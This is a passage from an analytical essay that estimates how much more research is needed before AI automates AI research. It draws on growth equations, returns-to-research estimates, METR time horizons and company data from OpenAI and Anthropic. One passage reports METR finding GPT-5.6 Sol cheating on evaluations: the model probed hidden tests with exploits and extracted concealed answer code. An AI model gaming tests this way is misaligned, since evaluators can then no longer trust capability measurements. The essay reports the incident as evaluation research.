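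The sample was also small and informal. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) describes such participants as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress". When AI Impacts put a similar question to machine learning researchers in 2016, the 107 usable answers implied a median of only 36 years from 2020. Two thirds of respondents said progress was accelerating. Answers from the eight people with at least twenty years in their subfield implied 142 years, while answers from those with less than ten years implied 24. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, had already noticed that Hanson's numbers conflicted with surveys asking for a date, which typically gave thirty or forty years. She suggested that he might have happened to pick slow subfields or researchers who were hard to impress.

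Later events have contradicted the estimates for language most. At a constant rate of progress, Cardie's answer implies human-level language processing in 2093 and Kautz's implies it in 2196, though Kautz reported that progress was accelerating. By 2026, language models were writing most of the code at leading AI companies and answering research questions in mathematics. The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw in 2012 was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges considered 27% of the sentences true and 8% relevant to the main event. Commercial models now describe videos routinely.

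Hanson asked people to judge each field as they had conceived of it twenty years earlier. This was a sensible precaution, because people looking back can define a field around whatever has gone well. But it also meant the survey could miss progress from an unexpected source. None of his respondents assessed machine learning or deep learning, which produced most of the later advances in language processing.

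Hanson's forecast of at least a century hasn't strictly failed, since it runs to 2112 and covers human-level ability across AI's subfields, including robotics. In The Blaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he says AGI probably won't arrive until 2150. He left graduate school for AI research after reading about dramatic demonstrations in 1983. He says similar demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950 and misled people each time, because people are bad at judging how far the field has to go. If he is right, his experts' estimates of 5% and 10% are unreliable too.

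## How much progress a doubling of research buys

Hanson's experts gave their impressions of how far AI had come. Economists instead relate the amount of research to a measured result, such as the computation needed to train a model of a given quality. If each doubling of research has improved software by a steady factor, a forecaster who knows how much improvement the threshold requires can calculate the effort ratio.

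### The research production equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the standard equation in 1995, and most detailed models of AI progress use some version of it. In it, software efficiency S rises at a speed of

dS/dt = a X^λ S^(1 − β).

X is the amount of research done per year, and a is a constant that converts research into progress. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work and is 1 if there is none. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. If β is 0.65 and software becomes ten times as efficient, the same researchers produce less than a quarter of the percentage growth they did before.

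According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the forecast in AI 2027 implicitly set β to zero. This meant that if AI doubled researchers' output, the growth rate of software would also double permanently. If β is positive, the extra growth fades as the remaining problems get harder. Correcting this, and lowering the estimates of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding, pushed the forecast date for the superhuman coder about two years later.

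To get from the equation to an effort ratio, suppose that λ is 1 and that software efficiency started close to zero. Dividing both sides by S^(1 − β) and adding up over time gives

S^β = aβ × (total research so far).

Software efficiency is therefore proportional to total research raised to the power 1/β. This exponent is r, the returns to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research doubles. If λ is below 1 and research has grown steadily for a long time, r is λ/β instead.

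Now suppose that the threshold requires software D times as efficient as today's. Total research has to grow by a factor of 1 + k, so (1 + k)^r = D and

k = D^(1/r) − 1.

If r is 1.5, doubling total research (k = 1) makes software about 2.8 times as efficient (2^1.5). Making it 1,000 times as efficient takes 100 times as much total research (1,000^(2/3)), so k is 99. The table gives k for other values of r.

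| r | Gain in software from doubling total research | k for a 10-fold gain | k for a 100-fold gain | k for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3-fold | 315 | 100,000 | 32 million |
| 0.8 | 1.7-fold | 17 | 315 | 5,600 |
| 1.2 | 2.3-fold | 5.8 | 45 | 315 |
| 1.5 | 2.8-fold | 3.6 | 21 | 99 |
| 3.6 | 12-fold | 0.9 | 2.6 | 5.8 |

The equal-effort claim holds only if the threshold is 2^r times today's software level. With r between 0.8 and 1.5, that is roughly two to three times today's level.

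### Estimates of r

Most published estimates for software are based on *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which compares the growth of research in several fields with records of how efficient their programs became. The table gives the paper's 90% intervals alongside the central estimates that Forethought reports from the same work. Satisfiability solvers search for true-or-false values that meet a set of logical conditions, and linear programming finds the best plan under fixed constraints.

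| Field | Central r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning from less practice) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Not listed |

These intervals are too wide to settle much about k. For a tenfold gain in reinforcement learning, k is about 150 at the bottom of the interval and 0.9 at the top. The best data are for chess, where r is below 1 and the link between research and progress is statistically clear. *Estimating Idea Production* warns that a poor measure of research makes everything calculated from it unreliable. It tests the usual data for the whole economy and can't rule out that measured research had no influence on productivity.

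Forethought gives most weight to computer vision as the closest match to modern AI, then adjusts upwards. Improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and giving a model tools, add to the gains from better training methods and might double r. New capabilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. Forethought's resulting best guess is an r of roughly 1 to 4. Its later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after allowing for limited computing power. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill on three subfields of AI. Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), uses 1.25.

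These figures agree more closely than the evidence justifies, because several come from the same few datasets. GATE takes its value directly from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, whose estimates are also the starting point for Forethought's two papers.

Returns elsewhere vary much more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* models technology across the whole economy with a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4. These imply an r of only 0.31, so doubling all past research would raise the level of technology by 24%. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate that r was about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though this may be somewhat too high. With an r of 5, a 1,000-fold gain would take little further research, with a k of 3.

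### Researchers or computers?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a simpler way to estimate r, which is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works if both have grown steadily for a long time. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of how fast software efficiency grows. One is threefold a year for pretraining, the long first phase of training a language model. Estimates for the whole development process range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year, while another study found only 1.5-fold a year for small training runs.

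The table divides three of these rates by three measures of research growth. Staff and computation together at leading companies grow by a factor of 3 a year, and their staff alone by a factor of 2.4. The number of AI researchers everywhere grows by 27% a year, the middle of niplav's range for the period since 2012. The divisions use the logarithms of the yearly growth factors.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r, company staff and computation | r, company staff alone | r, all AI researchers |
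|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 2.6 | 9.6 |

If software efficiency triples each year, r is 1.0 when effort is measured in company research and 4.6 when it is measured in researcher-years across the field. A 1,000-fold gain in efficiency then has a k of 999 in the first unit and 3.5 in the second. Both values imply the same wait of a little over six years, given how fast effort grows in each unit. A forecaster who applies r from one unit to past effort measured in another will get k badly wrong.

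The highest values also credit researchers with some progress that came from computing power. AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, and the computing power available for experiments has grown along with the number of researchers. Without that growth, part of the measured progress might have stopped. The study behind the 1.5-fold figure found faster progress, about 2.5-fold a year, in the largest training runs, which suggests that some improvements help only at large scale. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to use changes in the relative prices of researchers and computation to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computation, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

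There is also evidence that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. Before training GPT-4, OpenAI predicted some of its properties from models that had used less than a thousandth of the computation. Better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs, so researchers can run more of them on the same machines. Forethought still lowers its best guess from 1–4 to 0.5–2 for a scenario where computing power stops growing.

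That lower range applies after AI takes over research. The higher range is more relevant to the effort needed to get there, as long as computing power keeps growing at its usual pace relative to the number of researchers. If chip supply grew more slowly while hiring continued, each new researcher-year would produce less progress than the historical r implies, and k, measured in researcher-years, would rise.

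Dividing growth rates can also overestimate returns, and *Estimating Idea Production* found that it probably does so substantially in computer chess. If software has recently improved faster than its research inputs can sustain, the ratio of the two growth rates will be higher than the long-run return.

### Kwa's model

An estimate of r gives k only if the forecaster also knows D, the improvement that the threshold requires. Thomas Kwa's model for METR, published in February 2026, supplies one by linking AI capability to the share of research tasks that AI can do. Its first equation is a version of Jones's:

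dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α C^ζ S^(1 − β).

L is human labour, C is computation, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. Kwa divides L by 1 − f, assuming that people work only on the remaining tasks. The exponents α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) determine the contributions of labour and computation.

The second equation determines f. Kwa uses an S-shaped logistic curve, which is easiest to write in terms of the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks:

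f/(1 − f) = (C × S/H)^v.

C × S is effective compute, and H is the amount AI needs to do half the tasks. The exponent v sets how quickly automation increases as AI becomes more capable, and is unrelated to Davidson's virtual successes. If 1/v is 2.85, doubling the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks takes 2^2.85, or about seven times, as much effective compute.

Kwa's model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model he based it on. He describes his parameter values as "basically educated guesses" drawn from other forecasting models and from asking around, and says the project took about 15 hours.

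| Parameter | Kwa's assumption | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year | 5-fold |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 | 2.85 |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026, f | 25% to 50% | 37.5% |
| Labour's share of the exponents, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 | 0.235 |
| Sum of the exponents, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 |
| Difficulty exponent, β | 0.3 to 1 | 0.65 |
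| Growth of labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year | |
| Growth of computation | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then gradually slower | |

Kwa calls three of his choices deliberately conservative. He rules out any built-in acceleration of the time horizon, he never lets AI automate every task, and he assumes that extra work on one task can't make up for missing work on another. He admits that another choice favours faster progress, because his formula lets enough computation make up for any shortage of labour. In the AI Futures model, by contrast, even unlimited computation can't produce unlimited progress.

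He would have liked to test the model on data from before 2026, but he thinks this probably isn't feasible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025 and he is mainly modelling the effect of automation. The model's output therefore depends on judgement throughout, and its equations mainly keep those judgements consistent.

At the middle values, 1/β is 1.54, so if labour and computation together double research output, software efficiency rises about 2.9-fold. If labour alone doubled, software efficiency would eventually rise by only about 25%, because labour's exponent is about 0.21. Kwa's guesses therefore imply that most of the progress comes from computation rather than researchers, which is disputed.

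### The effort ratio for three levels of automation

The values below are derived from Kwa's middle assumptions, because he doesn't calculate an effort ratio. They assume that labour doubles and computation grows 2.6-fold every year, and leave out the slowdown he assumes after 2029 and the boost that further automation gives to research.

In January 2026, AI can do 37.5% of tasks, or 0.6 automated tasks for each unautomated one. At 90% the ratio is 9, which is 15 times as high, so effective compute has to rise by a factor of 15^2.85, or about 2,250. Growth in computation supplies part of that increase, and better software must supply the rest. On these assumptions, research output grows about 2.2-fold a year, and the two gains multiply to about 2,250 when computation has grown 24-fold and software efficiency 92-fold. A 92-fold gain in software efficiency requires 92^0.65, or about 19, times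 as much total research, so k is 18.

| Share of research tasks automated | Required rise in effective compute | Part from computation | Part from software | k, in the model's research units | k, in staff-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.4-fold | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 2,250-fold | 24-fold | 92-fold | 18 | 9 |
| 99% | 2.1 million-fold | 475-fold | 4,400-fold | 230 | 86 |

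The last column counts only people, on the assumption that staff numbers also doubled every year in the past. Its figures are lower because much of the growth in research output comes from computers.

On these assumptions, the equal-effort claim is about right for AI that can do half of research tasks. One more doubling of research would raise the automated share from 37.5% to about 53%, and a k of 3 would raise it to 68%. AI at either level would still be far from able to replace a company's programmers or researchers. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies k by 13. Cutting the remaining tasks by a given fraction takes the same proportional increase in effective compute each time, but each such increase requires more research than the last.

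These results depend heavily on computation continuing to grow. If it stopped growing in January 2026 and software had to supply the whole increase, k would be 1.6 for 50% of tasks, 150 for 90% and nearly 13,000 for 99%. Leaving out the boost that automation gives to research matters less. At 99% automation, people would put 62.5 times as much labour into each remaining task as they do now, but this would raise research output only 2.4-fold. Faster research would also give computation less time to grow, so software would have to supply more of the gain and k would be somewhat higher.

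Small changes in the guesses have large effects. If only 1/v varies across Kwa's range, k for 90% of tasks runs from 3.8 to 72, and k for 99% runs from 17 to about 2,900. Varying β alone moves the 90% figure from 3.9 to 48. For 50% of tasks, k depends most on the share of tasks AI could already do in January 2026. It is 2.4 if that share was a quarter and zero if it was half.

The measure of past effort is just as uncertain. In the model's units, all past research equals only about one year of work at the rate of January 2026. This follows from the equation and isn't one of Kwa's assumptions. Total past research, in years at the current rate, is 1 divided by the product of β and software's growth rate. Because software grows fivefold a year, it can't have a long history of equally productive research behind it. The result is close to the 14 months that a company needs to repeat its own past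 work if its staff has long grown 2.4-fold a year.

In niplav's model, past research across the whole field amounts to about five years of current work. Dividing the same remaining research by five years gives a k of 0.15 for half of tasks, 3.4 for 90% and 44 for 99%. Combining the two models this way requires assuming that most past AI research did not make today's methods more efficient. If so, the 90% level is close to the order-of-magnitude range's upper limit of about 3, and the 99% level is well outside the range.

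Kwa's middle values also show why dividing growth rates can mislead. Software efficiency grows fivefold a year and research output 2.2-fold, which would suggest an r of 2. But the equation uses an r of 1.54, at which research growing at that pace can sustain software growth of only about 3.4-fold a year. Software is currently growing faster than that, and the model assumes that this growth will slow unless automation or faster growth in inputs makes up the difference.

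### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures model uses the same research equation but sets the distance to the threshold differently. It plots METR's time horizon against effective compute and extends the trend to the horizon an automated coder would need, which is a guess. The effective compute at that point becomes the requirement for the automated coder. The model then simulates how quickly companies will reach it as their staff and computing power grow and AI takes over more of the coding.

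Coding labour and computation together determine how many experiments a company can run. The model multiplies that number by research taste, which Kwa leaves out, to get the X in Jones's equation.

The result depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Suppose the automated coder needs a horizon fifteen doublings longer than today's, and the next doubling takes twice as much effective compute. If every later doubling also takes a factor of two, the automated coder needs 2^15, or about 33,000, times today's effective compute. If each doubling of the horizon instead takes 10% fewer doublings of effective compute than the one before, all fifteen take only about eight doublings of effective compute, or a 250-fold increase.

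If software accounted for the whole gain and r were 1.5, k would be about 1,000 in the first case and 38 in the second. METR criticises r because changing it moves the forecast date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and nobody can measure r well from a few years of data.

The authors favour the accelerating version because they expect AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of every length. No finite horizon could describe such a system, so in their view the horizon must become infinite at some point. If each doubling of the horizon is 10% easier than the last, infinitely many of them take only ten doublings of effective compute. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that even a superintelligent system is finite, so its horizon might keep rising from 100 years to 1,000 and then 10,000 without ever becoming infinite. The reply accepts that steady exponential trends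 are much more common, but maintains that this one should accelerate.

Even if that is right, it shows only that the trend must bend eventually. The bend could come long after the automated coder, in which case a steady trend would give better forecasts until then. The required horizon is also a guess. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, asks whether one month would be enough or it would take 100 years. These differ by about ten doublings, so the choice of horizon could matter as much as the shape of the curve.

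Kwa bases his model on the share of tasks automated, partly to avoid these problems. He argues that direct estimates of how much AI helps researchers can give much narrower forecasts than the time horizon can, but so far his starting point is also a guess.

### Breakthroughs, walls and the shape of the curve

Progress is smooth in all these models, but a new method could deliver a large gain at once. Forethought cites an analysis in which single improvements made after training often helped as much, in particular domains, as a fivefold increase in training computation, and occasionally as much as about a hundredfold increase. Suppose someone finds a method tomorrow that makes software 100 times as efficient for every research task, without making later progress harder. With Kwa's middle values, k would fall from 18 to 2.4 for 90% of tasks, and from 230 to 42 for 99%.

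The usual reply is that past growth already includes breakthroughs. If software efficiency has grown fivefold a year partly because of several large discoveries, a forecast based on that rate assumes that more will follow. Forethought argues that progress should be fairly smooth overall because a field works on many independent problems whose difficulty varies enormously, so researchers solve them steadily as effort grows. This reply is good for ordinary discoveries but weaker if AI research needs one specific ability that current methods lack. Kokotajlo considers two candidates plausible, learning continuously on the job and learning from as little data as people do. He says he wouldn't be surprised if progress so far had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level on either.

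Progress could instead stall. The equation assumes that r stays constant, but r must fall to zero as software approaches the best that a given amount of hardware can do. Some parts of the process may reach their limits early. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the low-level code that runs on chips already achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, its efficiency can only double. A part that stops improving also limits the gains from improving the others. If two steps of training each take half the computation and researchers nearly eliminate the computation needed for one, the total falls by only about half.

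A falling r greatly raises the effort ratio, k. If reaching the threshold needs a 1,000-fold gain in software and r stays at 1.5 throughout, k is 99. If r is 1.5 for the first tenfold gain and 0.5 for the remaining hundredfold, k is about 46,000. Forethought argues that there is no reason for the limit on software progress to lie just above human ability, since people are only the first animals clever enough to do science. That makes it unlikely that progress will stop just short of the threshold, but it doesn't rule out a long stretch of lower returns before then.

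Kwa replies that companies have repeatedly found new ways to turn resources into more capable models. They scaled up pretraining, then training on human feedback, then practice at long tasks, then the computation a model uses while answering. He thinks one or two more such discoveries could keep progress going. By his definition, progress hits a wall only if computing power and labour grow more slowly from about 2030, nobody makes a breakthrough in model design, and companies run out of useful ways to spend. His forecast of superhuman AI researchers before 2036 assumes there is no wall and no deliberate slowdown, and a sceptic would dispute the first assumption.

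The automation curve is the weakest part of the calculation. Kwa chose a logistic because it is the simplest function that keeps the automated share between 0 and 100%. He also gives an intuitive argument that once AI does most of the research, each step in capability should automate a constant fraction of what remains. But the last few tasks could be much easier or much harder to automate than this implies. If most of them are ordinary jobs that AI hasn't yet had the data to learn, they might all be automated at about the same time. Automation might take much longer if they include choosing which expensive experiments to run.

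The AI Futures model's curve for coding instead levels off at 105% by default, so AI can do all the coding once it is capable enough. Kwa calls that number somewhat arbitrary. Using the same 105% ceiling in his own equation, with his other middle values unchanged, cuts k for 99% of tasks from 230 to 38. It also gives a k of 46 for automating every task, which is impossible in his version. Neither curve is based on data at that end, because no company has yet automated 99% of its research.

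## How close measured systems are to doing AI research

By late 2026 there was a good deal of data on AI that does part of a company's research, but none on AI that does 99% of it. Most of the data is about programming, where evaluators can run an AI system's code to see whether it works. Tests of research judgement are rarer and more recent, and AI does much worse on them.

### Time horizons in programming

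The best-known measure of AI programming ability is the time horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks and had AI systems attempt the same ones. The time people needed strongly predicted whether AI would succeed. METR suspects that agents usually have the skill for each step but struggle to carry out many steps in sequence.

For each system, METR fits a curve of the form

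p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^s).

Here p is the chance of success on a task, t is the time a skilled person needs for it, h is the 50% time horizon, and s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the system succeeds half the time.

The horizon is much shorter if the system has to be reliable. METR's original figures for GPT-5, quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply that s is about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would succeed 90% of the time on nine-minute tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about half a minute. The 99% figure is an extrapolation that a few faulty tasks could make badly wrong, but the gap between the horizons at 50% and at high reliability is large on any reading.

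Whether 50% is good enough depends on how easily someone can check the result. If half of an agent's attempts succeed, the attempts are independent, and a reliable test shows which ones worked, then at least one of five attempts will succeed 97% of the time. Ryan Greenblatt's agents worked in similar conditions when they did what looked like months of programming for Redwood Research, since they could write tests and try again. His result is fairly strong evidence that k is well below 1 for programming that is easy to check, although he chose the projects and estimated the human time himself. It is weaker evidence about the automated coder, which must also do work that tests don't cover.

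The time horizons METR measures have grown quickly. In May 2026 it estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, gives the same model's 80% horizon as 4 hours.

The next measurement also went wrong, this time because the model cheated. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. On one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. On another, it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon is longer if METR counts these attempts as successes and shorter if it counts them as failures, but neither choice shows whether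 the model could have done the work honestly. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a robust measurement.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results. The new tests include more open-ended work and tasks that METR thinks would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

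The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. A factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

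The same proportional increase in task length is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of the time humans take. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in horizons was relatively easy to achieve, and forecasters who project the whole series forward assume that the next doublings will be as difficult, on average, as the earlier ones.

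### Success on real research tasks

Test tasks are tidier than the work researchers do, so records from inside the companies are more relevant. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) summarises a new set of records that OpenAI released in November 2026. Without help, OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of 4 to 8 hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, so the agents still fail or need a person's help on about two thirds of them.

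OpenAI measured this itself, using tasks that its staff had chosen to give to agents. It warns that staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. The figures would understate the agents' improvement if staff now delegate harder tasks, and overstate it if staff have learned to avoid the agents' weak spots. The agents' success rate was 72% for answering technical questions, but only 29% for building environments for training and testing models.

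OpenAI claims to have an automated research intern that can do some tasks that take a few days. Extending METR's curve from these two success rates gives an agent less than a one in five chance of finishing a three-day task unaided. That doesn't refute the claim, which allows for human direction, but we can infer little about systems that work alone from a k of zero for a supervised assistant.

The same curve gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours on OpenAI's real tasks, up from about 50 minutes in March. At that rate, the horizon doubles about every five months, a little slower than METR's trend. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents improved most on tasks they used to fail nearly always and, judging by the curve, much less on tasks where they were already fairly good. This calculation is rough because it uses only two success rates for each date, and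 80% is well outside their range.

Naam reaches a similar conclusion from more of the data. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or AI 2027's scenario would predict.

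For comparison, Naam estimates a benchmark horizon for the same models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. At 80% success, the benchmark estimate is 33 times the real figure for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Part of the gap comes from METR measuring task length by how long a generally skilled programmer takes. A specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. If the full tenfold difference applies, the remaining gap is only three- to fourfold.

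### What the horizons imply for k

To get an effort ratio from a horizon, a forecaster must pick the horizon that an automated coder needs. Daniel Kokotajlo's two candidates were a month and 100 years. The table shows the effort needed to reach each one from today's horizon if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The effort figures are based on researcher-years across the whole field doubling every three years and staff-years at the leading companies doubling every nine to ten months.

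| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Doublings | Wait | k, researcher-years in the field | k, staff-years at leading companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working week, on METR's tasks | One month | 2 | 7 months | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| One working week, on METR's tasks | 100 years | 12 | 3.7 years | 1.3 | 24 |
| 16 minutes at 80% success, on OpenAI's real tasks | One month | 9 | 2.8 years | 0.9 | About 10 |
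| 16 minutes at 80% success, on OpenAI's real tasks | 100 years | 20 | 5.9 years | 2.9 | About 170 |

In researcher-years, METR's results suggest that k for the automated coder is well below 1 if a month-long horizon is enough, and slightly above 1 if the coder needs a 100-year horizon. The real tasks suggest a k near 1 at best, and give less reason to assume that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If each doubling took a year, k for the month-long horizon would be between 7 and 8.

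It is unclear which starting point is right. Agents that can test their own work may not need 80% success at the first attempt, which favours METR's 50% figure. But an automated coder has to replace programmers working in their own codebase, where they are fast and the requests are vague, and OpenAI's tasks are much closer to those conditions. On balance, the evidence favours a k below about 3 for the automated coder in researcher-years, but doesn't rule out higher values.

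### The pace of research at Anthropic

Anthropic has an index of how much of its research its Claude models lead, under human supervision. The index rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). That would mean a k of about 0.3 in researcher-years, even for a demanding threshold.

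The index is a weak basis for such a low figure. Anthropic had its own models rate the work, and a rater can judge that a model led a project even when people made the few decisions that mattered. The index also rose suspiciously fast. Going from 1% to 26% multiplies the ratio of automated to unautomated work by 35. With the middle value in Thomas Kwa's automation curve, that would take a 25,000-fold increase in effective compute, and the actual increase over those six months was far smaller. Either Kwa's curve has automation rising far too slowly with compute, or the index partly measures how quickly staff have changed the way they work.

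METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study of a leading developer so far. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic supplied data on training, computation and unreleased models, and METR interviewed about 15 key staff. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR takes donations but no payment for such work, though the companies give it access to their models.

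METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the speed-up could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that training computation didn't start growing faster. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI but stresses that this estimate is very uncertain.

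These findings supersede Anthropic's earlier statement that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the company's August risk report already had a central estimate for the speed-up of just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The pace surprised close observers of the field. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

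Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepts that leaving them out makes METR's work harder to verify.

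The speed-up also has other explanations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR notes that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger. Naam thinks much of the public acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

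Even if METR's figures are right, Anthropic is still short of research parity. If its old pace of progress was 1, its current pace is 1.9. If AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, the company would progress at about 1.2 without AI, a little over a third slower than now. METR heard that AI mostly assists people and makes few contributions entirely on its own, so losing all its researchers would slow the company far more. McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

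A survey at OpenAI supports the same conclusion. It asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If work divides evenly among colleagues, the headcount answer implies that each person with agents does the work of about 1.7 people without them. If the agents could do AI research as well as people, staff would rather lose the whole team than the agents.

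That is far below what Anthropic's staff report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. At that rate, a team could lose 11 of every 12 members and still do the same amount of work. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In an earlier review of an Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. The OpenAI question is probably better because it asks about a trade-off, but the answers are still guesses about a situation nobody has experienced.

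The company data are therefore strong evidence that k is above zero for parity, and moderate evidence that it isn't enormous. If AI already contributes over a third of a leading developer's progress, it is unlikely to need a thousand times all past research to contribute most of it. Davidson (2026) drew a similar lesson in *Updates from METR report*. He had earlier worked out what past failure alone implies, and now says that AI is already much better at AI research than he had realised and that less progress is left to make before full automation.

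### More activity than output

Counts of what AI does usually rise much faster than measures of what it achieves. At OpenAI, the work agents do each day rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and the median researcher used about $2,400 of agent time a day at customer prices. Yet leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch AI's own estimate. Progress was therefore at most about a sixth faster, while activity rose elevenfold. OpenAI also says its models score higher on its version of the index than on the original.

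Software development in general shows the same pattern. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes work by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Programmers still have to decide what is worth building, review the code and persuade people to use the software. Most of that software is unrelated to AI research, so the study is only indirect evidence about k.

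This gap is evidence against a very low k for any threshold that requires AI to replace researchers. It is weaker evidence about the automated coder, because a system could write all the code a company needs while other steps delay the results. Some of the progress from the extra activity also may not show up yet, because agents that a researcher started in October won't have affected a model that finished training in August.

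### Tests of research judgement

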